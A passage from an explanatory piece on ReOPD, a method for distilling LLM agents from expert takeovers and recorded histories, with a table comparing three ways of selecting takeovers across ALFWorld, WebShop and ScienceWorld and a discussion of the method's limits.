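Their method also needs environments that a program can return to an earlier state, which excludes many live websites and services. A developer can still switch to the expert during the original run, but gets only one attempt from each state. ReOPD avoids live environments during learner training by using the expert's recorded histories, and each training rollout is at least four times faster than in ordinary distillation. However, ReOPD doesn't execute the learner's actions, so the data don't include the consequences of the learner's mistakes or recoveries from them.

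A missing success check is often easier to replace. Zhao and Yu selected takeovers in three ways and measured how well the resulting 4B learner performed.

| How the takeovers were selected | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among takeovers | 81.9% | 63.1% | 39.5% |
| A language model as judge | 82.6% | 55.9% | 50.3% |
| The task's own success signal | 85.9% | 65.0% | 49.0% |

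Both substitutes beat ordinary distillation in every environment, but neither was consistently better than the other. Agreement between experts is also harder to use when a task has many correct answers, because eight experts may write eight different working patches. Several experts misled by the same transcript may also agree on a wrong patch. In a long software task, running eight takeovers to the end can take more compute than the unit tests they would replace.
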